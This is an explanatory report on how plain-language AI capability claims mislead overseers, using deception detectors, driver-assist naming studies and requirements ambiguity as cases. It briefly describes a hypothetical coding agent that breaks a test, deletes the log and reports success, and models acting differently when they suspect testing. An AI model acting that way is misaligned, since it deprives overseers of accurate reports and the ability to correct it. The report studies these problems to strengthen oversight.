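# How plain-language capability claims mislead overseers about what AI systems actually do

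## What a capability claim is and who relies on it

A capability claim is a sentence in ordinary language saying that an AI system can do something, or that it does not do something. "The model can detect deception" is one example. People who oversee AI systems often rely on such claims because the tests behind them are long, technical and often unavailable to them. A regulator might read this claim in a developer's safety filing and allow a model onto the market partly because of it. A bank might read it in a brochure and buy the model to monitor its customer-service AI assistant. An engineer might hear it from a colleague, use the model to check a new AI system, see no alarms and approve the release.

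These people need the same five-word claim to hold under different conditions. The regulator needs it to hold for products and users that nobody has tested yet. The bank needs it to hold on its own customers' conversations, with no more alarms a day than its staff can investigate. The engineer needs it to hold for a model that may be lying deliberately, and perhaps skillfully. A test result that ought to satisfy the bank could be nearly useless to the engineer.

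All of them are overseers, people who must judge or supervise a system they did not build (the engineer may have built the model, but not the detector). The bank is also a deployer, an organisation that uses a system someone else built.

What it means to say that a system "can" do a task depends partly on the kind of system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". For a detector that runs whenever someone switches it on, "tried" is easy to interpret, and the main question is how often the detector succeeds and on what material. For a chat model asked to judge whether a statement is deceptive, the prompt and tools that the tester supplies can determine whether it succeeds. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that doesn't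 explain how the tester elicited the capability is a claim about one testing configuration.

### Where the sentences appear, and what they leave out

Launch posts contain many capability claims. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that testers found its new models "communicate more clearly" than earlier ones. A reader cannot tell from that sentence alone who the testers were or how they judged clarity.

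Some advertisements attach numbers to their capability claims. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, and the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, later took action against the company over that figure. Procurement documents use the same kind of language to describe what the buyer wants. DefenseScoop quotes a Pentagon solicitation for tools that give the official making the decision real-time "scoring information" on a person's credibility.

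Safety reports and system cards (the long technical documents that developers publish alongside a model) contain many claims about what a model does not do. Anthropic wrote of one model, Mythos 5.1, that its monitoring "did not find any instances of" long-horizon strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This claim depends on another, that the monitoring can detect such deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out that performance varies with the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability. The same report says policymakers have to navigate "a patchwork of benchmarks and sources".

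One claim that can be traced back to its test comes from June 2026, when Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5 was for everyone, with extra safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that Mythos 5 had shown a low level of misaligned behavior, a category that included deception, in an automated assessment, and that this level was similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. It added that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model was the same.

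Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the testing behind the word "low". For each model in the comparison, an AI "investigator" ran about 2,900 sessions in simulated scenarios, using about 1,450 largely handwritten scenario descriptions. Another AI model then read the sessions and scored the behavior on several dozen dimensions. The reported level of misaligned behavior is therefore a summary of scores that one model gave another in situations mostly invented by staff. Most of the alignment testing used Mythos 5 outside the company's products, and Anthropic states that most of it therefore gives no results for Fable 5. The sentence about Fable 5, the publicly released version, is largely an inference from the model the two versions share. Anthropic also ran a limited evaluation of Fable 5 and found it generally less vulnerable to misuse than the company's recent public models.

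The company also reported that Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. Attempts to suppress this did not change its behavior dramatically, which is somewhat reassuring, but the launch post did not mention the issue.

Nothing in the launch sentence is false on this evidence, and the post directs readers to the system card. But the card runs to more than 300 pages, and probably few readers of the post reached page 108, where the account of the sessions begins. Thousands of sessions were reduced to scores, the scores to a level, and the level to the word "low". Each step was reasonable, but the resulting sentence omits information that an overseer relying on it needs, including which system was tested, what situations it faced, and what rule the judge used to count something as deception.

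### The terms

A *construct*, such as honesty or coding skill, is the property that a test aims to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines it as a theoretical attribute that nobody can observe directly. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for a construct. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars. Regulators want to know whether a car drives safely, and as a proxy they can count disengagements, the moments when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Even an accurate count may fail to measure safety, so someone has to check the assumption that the two are linked.

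The assumption is easy to forget because scores look like measurements of length or weight. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explicitly contrasts them with measurements from rulers and scales, and separates four layers that a single score tends to merge. For deception, these might be the everyday notion, a worked-out definition (such as the one of strategic deception above), an instrument (say, 500 conversations with an answer key), and the resulting numbers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that treating a score as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means.

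The answer key consists of *labels*, the answers that someone recorded as correct for each test example, such as "lie" or "not a lie". Suppose an AI model gives the wrong capital for Australia. If the labeller counts any false statement as a lie, the label is "lie", but if the labeller also requires that the model had the right answer available, the label depends on evidence that the transcript alone may not contain.

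Labels also explain how a tool can end up with the wrong name. A *lie detector* here is a method that scores how likely an AI model's statement is to be a lie. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe a more ambitious tool, a deception detector, which detects an AI system's deceptive intent. Yet according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), developers have presented some tools as deception detectors even though their training examples in effect taught them to detect lies. Lying and deception can differ in practice, since a model can mislead someone using only true statements.

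Most detectors output a *score*, and someone has to choose a *threshold* above which the detector raises an alarm. If an AI model makes five statements, two of them lies, a detector might give the lies 0.9 and 0.4 and the honest statements 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it catches one lie, misses the other, and raises a *false alarm* on the honest statement that scored 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both lies, with the same false alarm. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm, but the detector still misses the lie that scored 0.4.

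*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example, here a lie, above a random negative one, here an honest statement. It does not depend on a threshold. The five statements make six pairs of one lie and one honest statement, and the lie has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but the bank will have to run its tool at one threshold, and AUROC does not give the number of false alarms at that threshold.

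That number depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is the share of cases in actual use that contain the thing being detected. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, a detector catches 90 percent of lies and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest statements. In a test set of 10,000 statements, half of them lies, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms are correct. If the same detector is used where only one statement in a thousand is a lie, then among 10,000 statements it catches 9 of the 10 lies and raises about 100 false alarms on the 9,990 honest statements. Fewer than one alarm in ten is then correct.

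The last two terms concern what happens when people or machines work towards a score. *Specification gaming* is when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

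*Proxy failure* is the broader term for any case in which a good score on the proxy no longer indicates good performance on the construct. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses the familiar example of teachers who teach to the test. It argues that rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that tends to make the proxy worse, but adds that the failure is often only partial. For instance, a car company judged on disengagements could tell its safety drivers to intervene less often. A proxy can also fail without such pressure. For example, a detector that works on English conversations may fail on a language absent from its training data.

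### Three ways to mislead

A claim can mislead because its words allow several meanings, or *readings*. In "the model can detect deception," the deception could be a customer's or the model's own, and it could include every false statement or only strategic deception. "Detect" could mean ranking lies above honest statements a little better than chance, or raising an alarm early enough for someone to act.

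Recent news about the Pentagon has some of this looseness. In *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, Stanciuc (2026) used "AI lie detector" for a tool that would detect lies told by people, though in research on AI models the phrase usually refers to lies told by the model. "AI" was ambiguous too. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reported on declassified slides and earlier official statements describing tools that would analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. When asked about criticism of these plans, the agency that vets security clearances replied that its current polygraph research involved no large language models, facial expression analysis or vocal analysis. It did not address the other models in the slides, which scan language for signs of deceptive speech. A reader who saw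 only "AI lie detector" could have pictured any of these.

In other cases the claim is clear but the evidence does not support it. Workado told customers that its product was "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content, in a task where random guessing is right about half the time. The agency alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries to develop it. The FTC's final order forbids the company to make claims about how well such products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them.

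A precisely worded claim can still mislead, even when the test seems appropriate, if the system got its score in an unintended way. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so the person watching thought it had succeeded. A deception detector could also get a misleading score. If every lying example in the test began with an instruction to lie, a detector that only recognised the instruction could get a perfect score, but it would miss lies from a model that hadn't been told to lie.

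It is useful to keep these problems apart because they have different remedies. Rewriting the sentence fixes an ambiguity but doesn't supply missing evidence. In Workado's case, testing on the deployer's own material would have exposed the gap. But running more tests of the same kind on the detector that recognises instructions would only produce further perfect scores, so someone has to look at how it gets them.

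Requirements engineering, a part of software and systems engineering, is the work of determining what a system must do, writing it down, and checking that the finished system does it. Its researchers have studied this kind of problem because customers state their needs in ordinary language, engineers build to their own understanding of the words, and a system can satisfy the written requirement and still fail in use.

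### The order of the checks

The checks depend on one another, so it helps to do them in order. An overseer starts with the claim's wording and the expectations it creates, then lists the possible readings. Experiments with driving-assistance systems offer some evidence on how wording shapes expectations. After settling on one reading, the overseer identifies the system version, data and tests that support it, and then checks whether those tests measured the right construct, which has been a difficulty for lie detectors for AI models. Only then is it worth calculating the error rate at the base rate found in actual use and examining how the system earned its score. A claim that a model misbehaves less than its predecessor needs all these checks and some extra ones, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The overseer puts the results in a claim record, which documents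 one claim's definition, evidence, assumptions and known failures, and can then compare it with legal requirements and what developers publish.

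## How wording changes what people expect of a system

The driver of a partly automated car is also an overseer. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver, who did not build the system, has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself anywhere). Most drivers know such a system by a brand name and a short description. Researchers can change both without changing the car, so driving assistance offers unusually direct evidence of how wording affects what people expect.

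### One car, two descriptions

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety of 90 drivers from around Washington, DC, who had never used a Level 2 system. All of them learned about Cadillac's Super Cruise, in a car with its badges covered. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and got training that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved the driver. The other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and got training that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Within each half, some people read a booklet, some watched a video, and some rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system.

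Neither version contained false information or omitted anything important for safety. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The wording made no visible difference to whether drivers understood this rule, the most important one, but it did change what they thought the car could do. Singer and Jenness described eight situations that could end in a collision, such as a car in the next lane moving into the driver's own. In all eight, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would avoid the crash by itself, although in most of them it probably would not. The group was also significantly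 more confident in 7 of 18 questions about ordinary driving, and its answers to the other 11 leaned the same way.

The drivers then used the system on about 31 miles of highway. In the first stretch the researchers analysed, the AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 81 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the DriveAssist group. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so this is a sign of confidence but not necessarily of misuse. Both groups had the system on for more than 90 percent of the route and drove at about the same speed.

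Half an hour with the real system did not correct the bad description. The two groups moved closer together, and afterwards they differed on only three of the eight collision questions. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group became more confident, while the AutonoDrive group's answers showed no significant change. Before the drive, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62 percent did. Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant drive, in which the system rarely met a situation it couldn't handle, raised people's overall opinion of it.

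Noticing the exaggeration didn't seem to help much either. After the drive, 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group as a whole still overestimated the system more than the other group did.

The evidence on reaction times is weaker. When the system handed back control without warning, 23 percent of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6 percent of the DriveAssist group. At the four-second cutoff the researchers had chosen in advance, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 22 percent of the time). The researchers had also often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which made the longer times hard to interpret. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's own fact sheet, *Impact of Information on Consumer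 Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), reports that AutonoDrive drivers were "more likely to take a very long time" to respond, but omits that the difference at the preset cutoff was not statistically significant.

Wording could still slow people's reactions. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) that used a more automated system. People who had read an introduction designed to promote trust took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash than people who had read one designed to lower it.

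### The name by itself

Singer and Jenness changed the name, the text, the pictures and the demonstrator's manner all at once, so their experiment can't show how much the name contributed. A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, comes closer to isolating the name's effect. According to *What's in a name?* (2020), the journal article on the survey, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers in 2018 and asked each driver about two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that the drivers were told only the names of the systems, not which companies made them.

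Of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other four names. With about 800 answers per name, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Few people thought a driver could safely nap, but the share was 6 percent for Autopilot and 3 percent for the other names.

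The name mattered less on other questions. IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) reports that 68 percent of respondents considered it safe to talk with a passenger while using Autopilot, against 60 to 65 percent for the other names. For both Autopilot and Super Cruise, 37 percent thought a driver could safely keep a foot away from the pedals.

Super Cruise was also the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it tracked their eyes instead. At most a third of the people asked about it guessed driving hands-free would be safe. The name "Super Cruise" may have led some people to underestimate the system, the opposite of the effect "Autopilot" may have had.

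The survey measured opinions, not driving. Although the interviewers did not mention Tesla, many people had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so their answers may reflect the product's reputation as well as the word. The survey and the experiment partly offset each other's weaknesses, since the survey varied only the name and the experiment observed people on a real road. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* reports an AAA poll in which 40 percent of 1,003 drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves. That poll adds less because the figure has no comparison group with plainer names.

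### What regulators and courts did about "Autopilot"

Officials had worried about the name "Autopilot" before these studies. Singer and Jenness recount that in 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported that overreliance on Autopilot was a factor in a fatal crash. One board member, Christopher Hart, added that drivers might conclude from the name that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task".

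In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla had misled consumers by marketing its cars with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had contested the charges. The department gave the company time to correct its marketing before any suspension of its licence to sell cars, and in February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state.

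The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports that Tesla has renamed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Tesla made the change to help the system win approval in Europe, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

California customers sued Tesla over its statement that cars sold since October 2016 contained the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of buyers could not sue together because they couldn't show that all of them had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). This latest ruling favored Tesla but did not decide whether the wording was misleading. Tesla denies the customers' claims, and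 the underlying case continues. The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

The appeals court's objection points to a gap between the experiments and ordinary life. Singer and Jenness knew what each driver had read or watched, but a buyer may have seen the company's website, a news story, a salesperson's demonstration or none of these. Someone who hears that a model "can detect deception" may likewise have seen any or none of them.

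### Mental-state words and the label "AI"

The same issue arises with language models, which people describe with words for mental states, such as "understands", "believes" or "cares". Researchers have tested whether these descriptions change how people react when the system itself stays the same.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a chatbot. The researchers told some participants that it had caring motives, some that it had manipulative ones, and the rest that it had no motives. People who believed the chatbot cared rated it as more trustworthy and more effective. The effect was stronger when the chatbot was more sophisticated.

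Changing a word or two has less effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, using human-like language for some people and not for others. Overall, people trusted the human-like versions no more than the others, and the kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 people use a simulated language model that referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". People rated the information from the "I" version as more accurate, but only in one of the contexts tested.

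In two experiments with about 1,000 people in total, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) called the same decision-making systems "algorithms", "artificial intelligence", "computer programs" and so on. The term had some effect on how complex participants thought a system was and how much they trusted it.

These findings fit the driving studies fairly well. Telling people something substantial about a system, such as that it cares about them or will save them work, seems to shift expectations more reliably than a single human-like word. However, the participants were members of the public rating systems that were mostly weaker than the ones people now use every day. An auditor who has test results might be less affected by the wording, or might be just as affected but less aware of it.

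### McDermott's test, and a reply to it

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts would have. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research was supposed to show, and may mislead himself as well as his readers.

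McDermott proposed giving a program's main loop a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then seeing whether one could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. He also thought the name of a famous program, the General Problem Solver, had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better.

An overseer can check what the claim "the model can detect deception" means by calling the model's output G0034. The claim becomes "the model can produce G0034", which is uninformative until someone adds what was measured. Perhaps G0034 was higher, on average, for 250 statements that staff had written as lies than for 250 that they had written as true. That is a real finding, and describing it this way doesn't encourage readers to assume, as the word "deception" does, that the output will also be high when a model misleads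 a customer by leaving something out.

A more recent version of the complaint concerns words with both a technical and an everyday meaning. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) discuss the term "glosslighting", coined for AI researchers' habit of using familiar human words for narrow technical functions. Researchers benefit from the everyday associations, and can deny having meant them when someone objects. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that "AI" can mean a method, a model, a product or an imagined future system, so a claim about one can't simply be carried over to another. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but it helps explain how a statement about one tested model can turn into a belief about AI in general.

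A strict ban on mental-state words would have a drawback, though. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that such words often give the best available prediction of what a complicated system will do. Predicting a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program is possible in principle, but hopelessly slow. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance and defended it in a 1987 book of that name. In his view, describing the computer this way is justified if it reliably predicts the computer's behavior, even if no one has discovered an inner wish to win.

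Suppose a coding agent breaks a test, deletes the log and reports success. An overseer who reads "The agent is hiding the failure" has reason to check other places where it could hide a failure. A list of the commands it ran would be accurate but would give the overseer much less guidance about what to check next.

McDermott and Dennett disagree less than they seem to. McDermott put the burden of proof on whoever uses an ambitious term, and Dennett's account implies what could count as proof. If "detects deception" is a good summary of G0034, G0034 should also be high for kinds of deception that its builders never showed it. If it is high only when a conversation contains an instruction to lie, "detects instructions to lie" predicts its behavior better and is the more accurate name. The meaningless name is therefore most useful as a temporary exercise, since a report full of such names would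 be too hard to read for most regulators to finish.

### Claiming too little

Samuel Bowman, a researcher on language models, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that modest descriptions of a system are not always safer than big claims. He accepted that hype was a problem in his field, but thought the reaction against it had led researchers to describe systems as weaker than they were.

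Researchers often cited old failures as if they applied to current systems. One of Bowman's main examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. The result was sound, but researchers kept citing it as evidence about language systems in general after much better ones had appeared. Tests made up of questions that a particular model got wrong cause a similar problem, because that model's low score is partly due to how the questions were chosen.

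Bowman worried that people who believe systems can't do something won't prepare for the harm it could cause, and that researchers who keep predicting failures that don't happen will lose credibility. An overseer needs as much evidence for "the model cannot deceive its monitors" as for "the model can detect deception", and acting on the first when it is false could be worse. Claims that a model can't do something also go out of date quickly, because the next model may well be able to do it.

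A dispute from 2026 shows how a cautious-sounding sentence can leave readers with too low an estimate. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version stated that AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) makes clear that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI.

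METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added in the same version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

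Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence was true of that indicator, but it gave readers little idea how close the estimate was to 2, or that the company thought the threshold might already have been crossed. Advertisers have an obvious reason to round up, as Workado's "98 percent" showed. A developer whose own safety policy attaches consequences to a threshold has a reason to stay below it, whether or not that played a part here.

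In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It disagreed about the pace of research and about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. METR had raised a related objection to Anthropic's previous report, from February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it argued that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely. A statement such as "AI cannot yet do our research for us" may therefore be true and reassure people about full automation, while leaving out how much AI is already speeding up research.

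Outsiders can't fully check METR's side of this either. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

That study has its own "twice as fast" figure, which measures something different. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The baseline is an earlier period when researchers already had some help from AI, not a world without AI. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80 percent of the increase was due to AI. Anthropic staff who answered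 informal polls said the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the METR study by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This summary omits the finding's restriction to well-specified tasks. A reader who compared it with Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily think the two statements contradicted each other, although they describe different quantities at different dates.

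## Listing the possible readings of a claim

Listing what each figure could mean clears up the apparent conflict between Anthropic and METR. The same step is the first check on any capability claim. It comes before looking at the evidence, because someone who has seen a test result can easily assume that the claim means whatever the test measured.

### The pump requirement

Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, discuss a rule that software must stop a water tank's pumps when the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level in a real tank goes up and down constantly, so the software needs a way to turn four seconds of changing measurements into a yes or no. It could use the mean level, the median, the root mean square (square the measurements, average them and take the square root) or the minimum. The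 engineers used the minimum without noticing they had a choice.

Suppose there are waves in the tank, and over four seconds the sensor measures 105, 107, 99, 106, 108, 99, 105 and 107 meters. The mean is 104.5, the median is 105.5 and the root mean square is about 104.6, so the pumps stop under any of these three readings. The minimum is 99, so under the engineers' reading the pumps keep running for as long as a trough below 100 meters passes the sensor every four seconds, however high the crests are.

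Kamsties and colleagues add that the root mean square would be the standard interpretation in many other branches of engineering. People with different training can therefore each be sure of a different meaning, so none of them will think to ask which one was intended.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Some ambiguities are purely linguistic, and anyone who knows the language can find them. "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours" could call for a forecast, or for a display of the current weather that stays on for a day. "The model flags lies and omissions that harm customers" might cover all lies or only harmful ones. Readers can usually work out from context which meaning the writer intended.

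The problem in the pump rule is harder to spot because the English is clear. Only someone who knows about waves, or about the ways engineers average measurements, will see it. In one requirements document that Kamsties and colleagues mention, reviewers reported 4 linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on knowledge of the project or its field.

Two ambiguities from their catalogue are common in capability claims. A noun can refer to one object or to a whole class, so "the model" may mean the tested version or every version sold under the same name. A sentence can also describe either a fact or an aim. A programmer might read "The lift doors never open between floors" as saying that a mechanical lock already prevents this, or that the software has to. In a brochure, "the assistant does not mislead customers" might be a test result, or only a description of what the developer trained the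 assistant to do.

A vague word has no definite boundary. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examined a Dutch software project and found that vagueness was the most common problem, affecting 58 of 102 sampled requirements. One of these called for processing "within a reasonable time frame". Each reading of a vague word is a possible cutoff, such as an hour or a night, and someone has to choose one.

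People often settle on one meaning without realising that there are others. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents*, calls this subconscious disambiguation. In his example, a client wants something to protect a small group of people from "the hostile elements of their environment". The client means an igloo, but the analyst immediately thinks of a space station. Writers may also miss other readings of their own words because they know what they meant. The handbook *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* cites the consultant Don Gause, who put "too much unrecognized disambiguation" among the five most important sources of requirements failure.

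### Ways of finding the readings

According to Kamsties and colleagues, the most effective method is to ask several people separately what the text means and compare their answers. They consider this practical only for small sets of requirements, but a capability claim is usually a single sentence, so the effort is much less of an obstacle. The readers should have different backgrounds, because people with the same training may all settle on the same reading without noticing the others.

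De Bruijn and Dekkers had three professionals spend two and a half days writing down what each of the 102 requirements meant, and then meet to compare their answers. The three disagreed on 66 of the requirements. For 25 of those, each person had a different interpretation.

Two other reviewers went through the same requirements with a checklist of types of ambiguity. They marked more than 80 as ambiguous, including many that all three professionals had understood the same way, but missed 10 that the professionals had read differently, so it seems worth using both methods. A checklist has to name particular things to look for. As Kamsties and colleagues point out, asking reviewers whether a sentence is ambiguous doesn't help much, because the main difficulty is that people don't notice the ambiguity.

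Another method is to ask the questions someone would have to answer to build a formal model of the sentence, such as a diagram of a system's states. For example, a requirement might say to "raise an alert" when certain aircraft approach. A state diagram has to show the alert either as a single action when an aircraft first meets the condition or as an activity that continues for as long as the aircraft meets it. Kamsties and colleagues recommend asking such questions without building the model. People who do build one often make the choice unconsciously and end up with a precise version of the wrong requirement.

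In tests at two German universities, students who reviewed a requirements document with a general technique found 18 percent of its ambiguities, while those who used a technique tailored to the kind of system found 25 percent in the same time. Students who wrote a formal model from the document noticed only 9 percent. Even with the tailored technique, a team of three working for a total of 4.5 hours missed about three-quarters of the ambiguities. A professional studying one sentence should do better than students reading a long document, but these results are a good reason not to assume that a list of readings is complete.

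An overseer might want a language model to list the possible readings. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on programming tasks with deliberately ambiguous descriptions. The models had to write code without asking for clarification. On one set of tasks, pairs of programs that GPT-4 wrote from the same description gave different test results 14 percent of the time when the description was clear and 28 percent of the time when it was ambiguous. Only about half of the descriptions that the models flagged as ambiguous really were. The newest of the six models dates from January 2025, and current ones may do much better. Even a model that can't reliably tell whether a sentence is ambiguous can help by suggesting readings that a person has missed.

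### The readings of "the model can detect deception"

Imagine having to write a program that marks this claim as true or false. The programmer would need an answer to each of these questions:

| Question | Readings that the sentence allows |
|---|---|
| Who deceives? | A person writing to the model; another AI system; the model itself |
| What counts as deception? | Any false statement; a false statement by a speaker who had the right answer; strategic deception by means of false statements; strategic deception by any means, including true statements and omissions |
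| What evidence does the detector use? | The words of the conversation; the words and a record of what the system did; the system's internal computations |
| How often does it succeed? | At least once; more often than guessing; nearly always, with few false alarms |
| Among which cases? | Statements that staff wrote for a test; lies that an AI system told on instruction; uninstructed deception in simulated tasks; whatever happens in the deployer's own use |

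The bank from the start of this report bought the model to monitor its customer-service assistant, so it assumes the deceiver is the assistant. A vendor whose model spots fraudulent customers could honestly have written the same sentence.

Suppose the bank's assistant truthfully tells a customer that an account has no monthly fee but doesn't mention the yearly fee. Only the broadest definition in the table could count this as deception, and only if the assistant was trying to mislead the customer, which may be hard to establish for an AI model.

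A detector can work only where the evidence it needs is available. If a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, a detector with access only to this message has little evidence for judging whether the report is true. If it also had access to the agent's commands, it could check whether the agent ran the tests. A deployer who receives only text can't use a detector that needs the monitored system's internal computations.

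"Can" is vague in the same way as "reasonable time frame". A single successful demonstration justifies the word in one ordinary sense, but would not be enough for the bank. The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook because no word in the sentence refers to it.

The claim that a model detects deception in conversations is also ambiguous, in much the same way as the pump rule. Suppose a detector scores each statement separately, and a conversation contains 39 honest statements that score 0.1 each and one lie that scores 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the conversation if it uses the highest score, but not if it uses the average, which is 0.12. A vendor could make the same claim in either case, and a buyer who had never worked with detectors would be unlikely to ask which rule it used.

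The table alone allows 432 combinations (3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4). Nobody needs to write them all out, since many are implausible and an overseer can ignore any difference that wouldn't change the decision.

Some differences between readings would reverse a decision, such as that of an engineer who is about to approve the release of a new AI system because the detector raised no alarms on it. The claim could mean that the detector usually gives higher scores to lies that a model told on instruction than to honest statements. It could also mean that the detector raises an alarm in nine out of ten cases where an AI system strategically deceives its supervisors without being told to, and almost never raises one when a system is honest.

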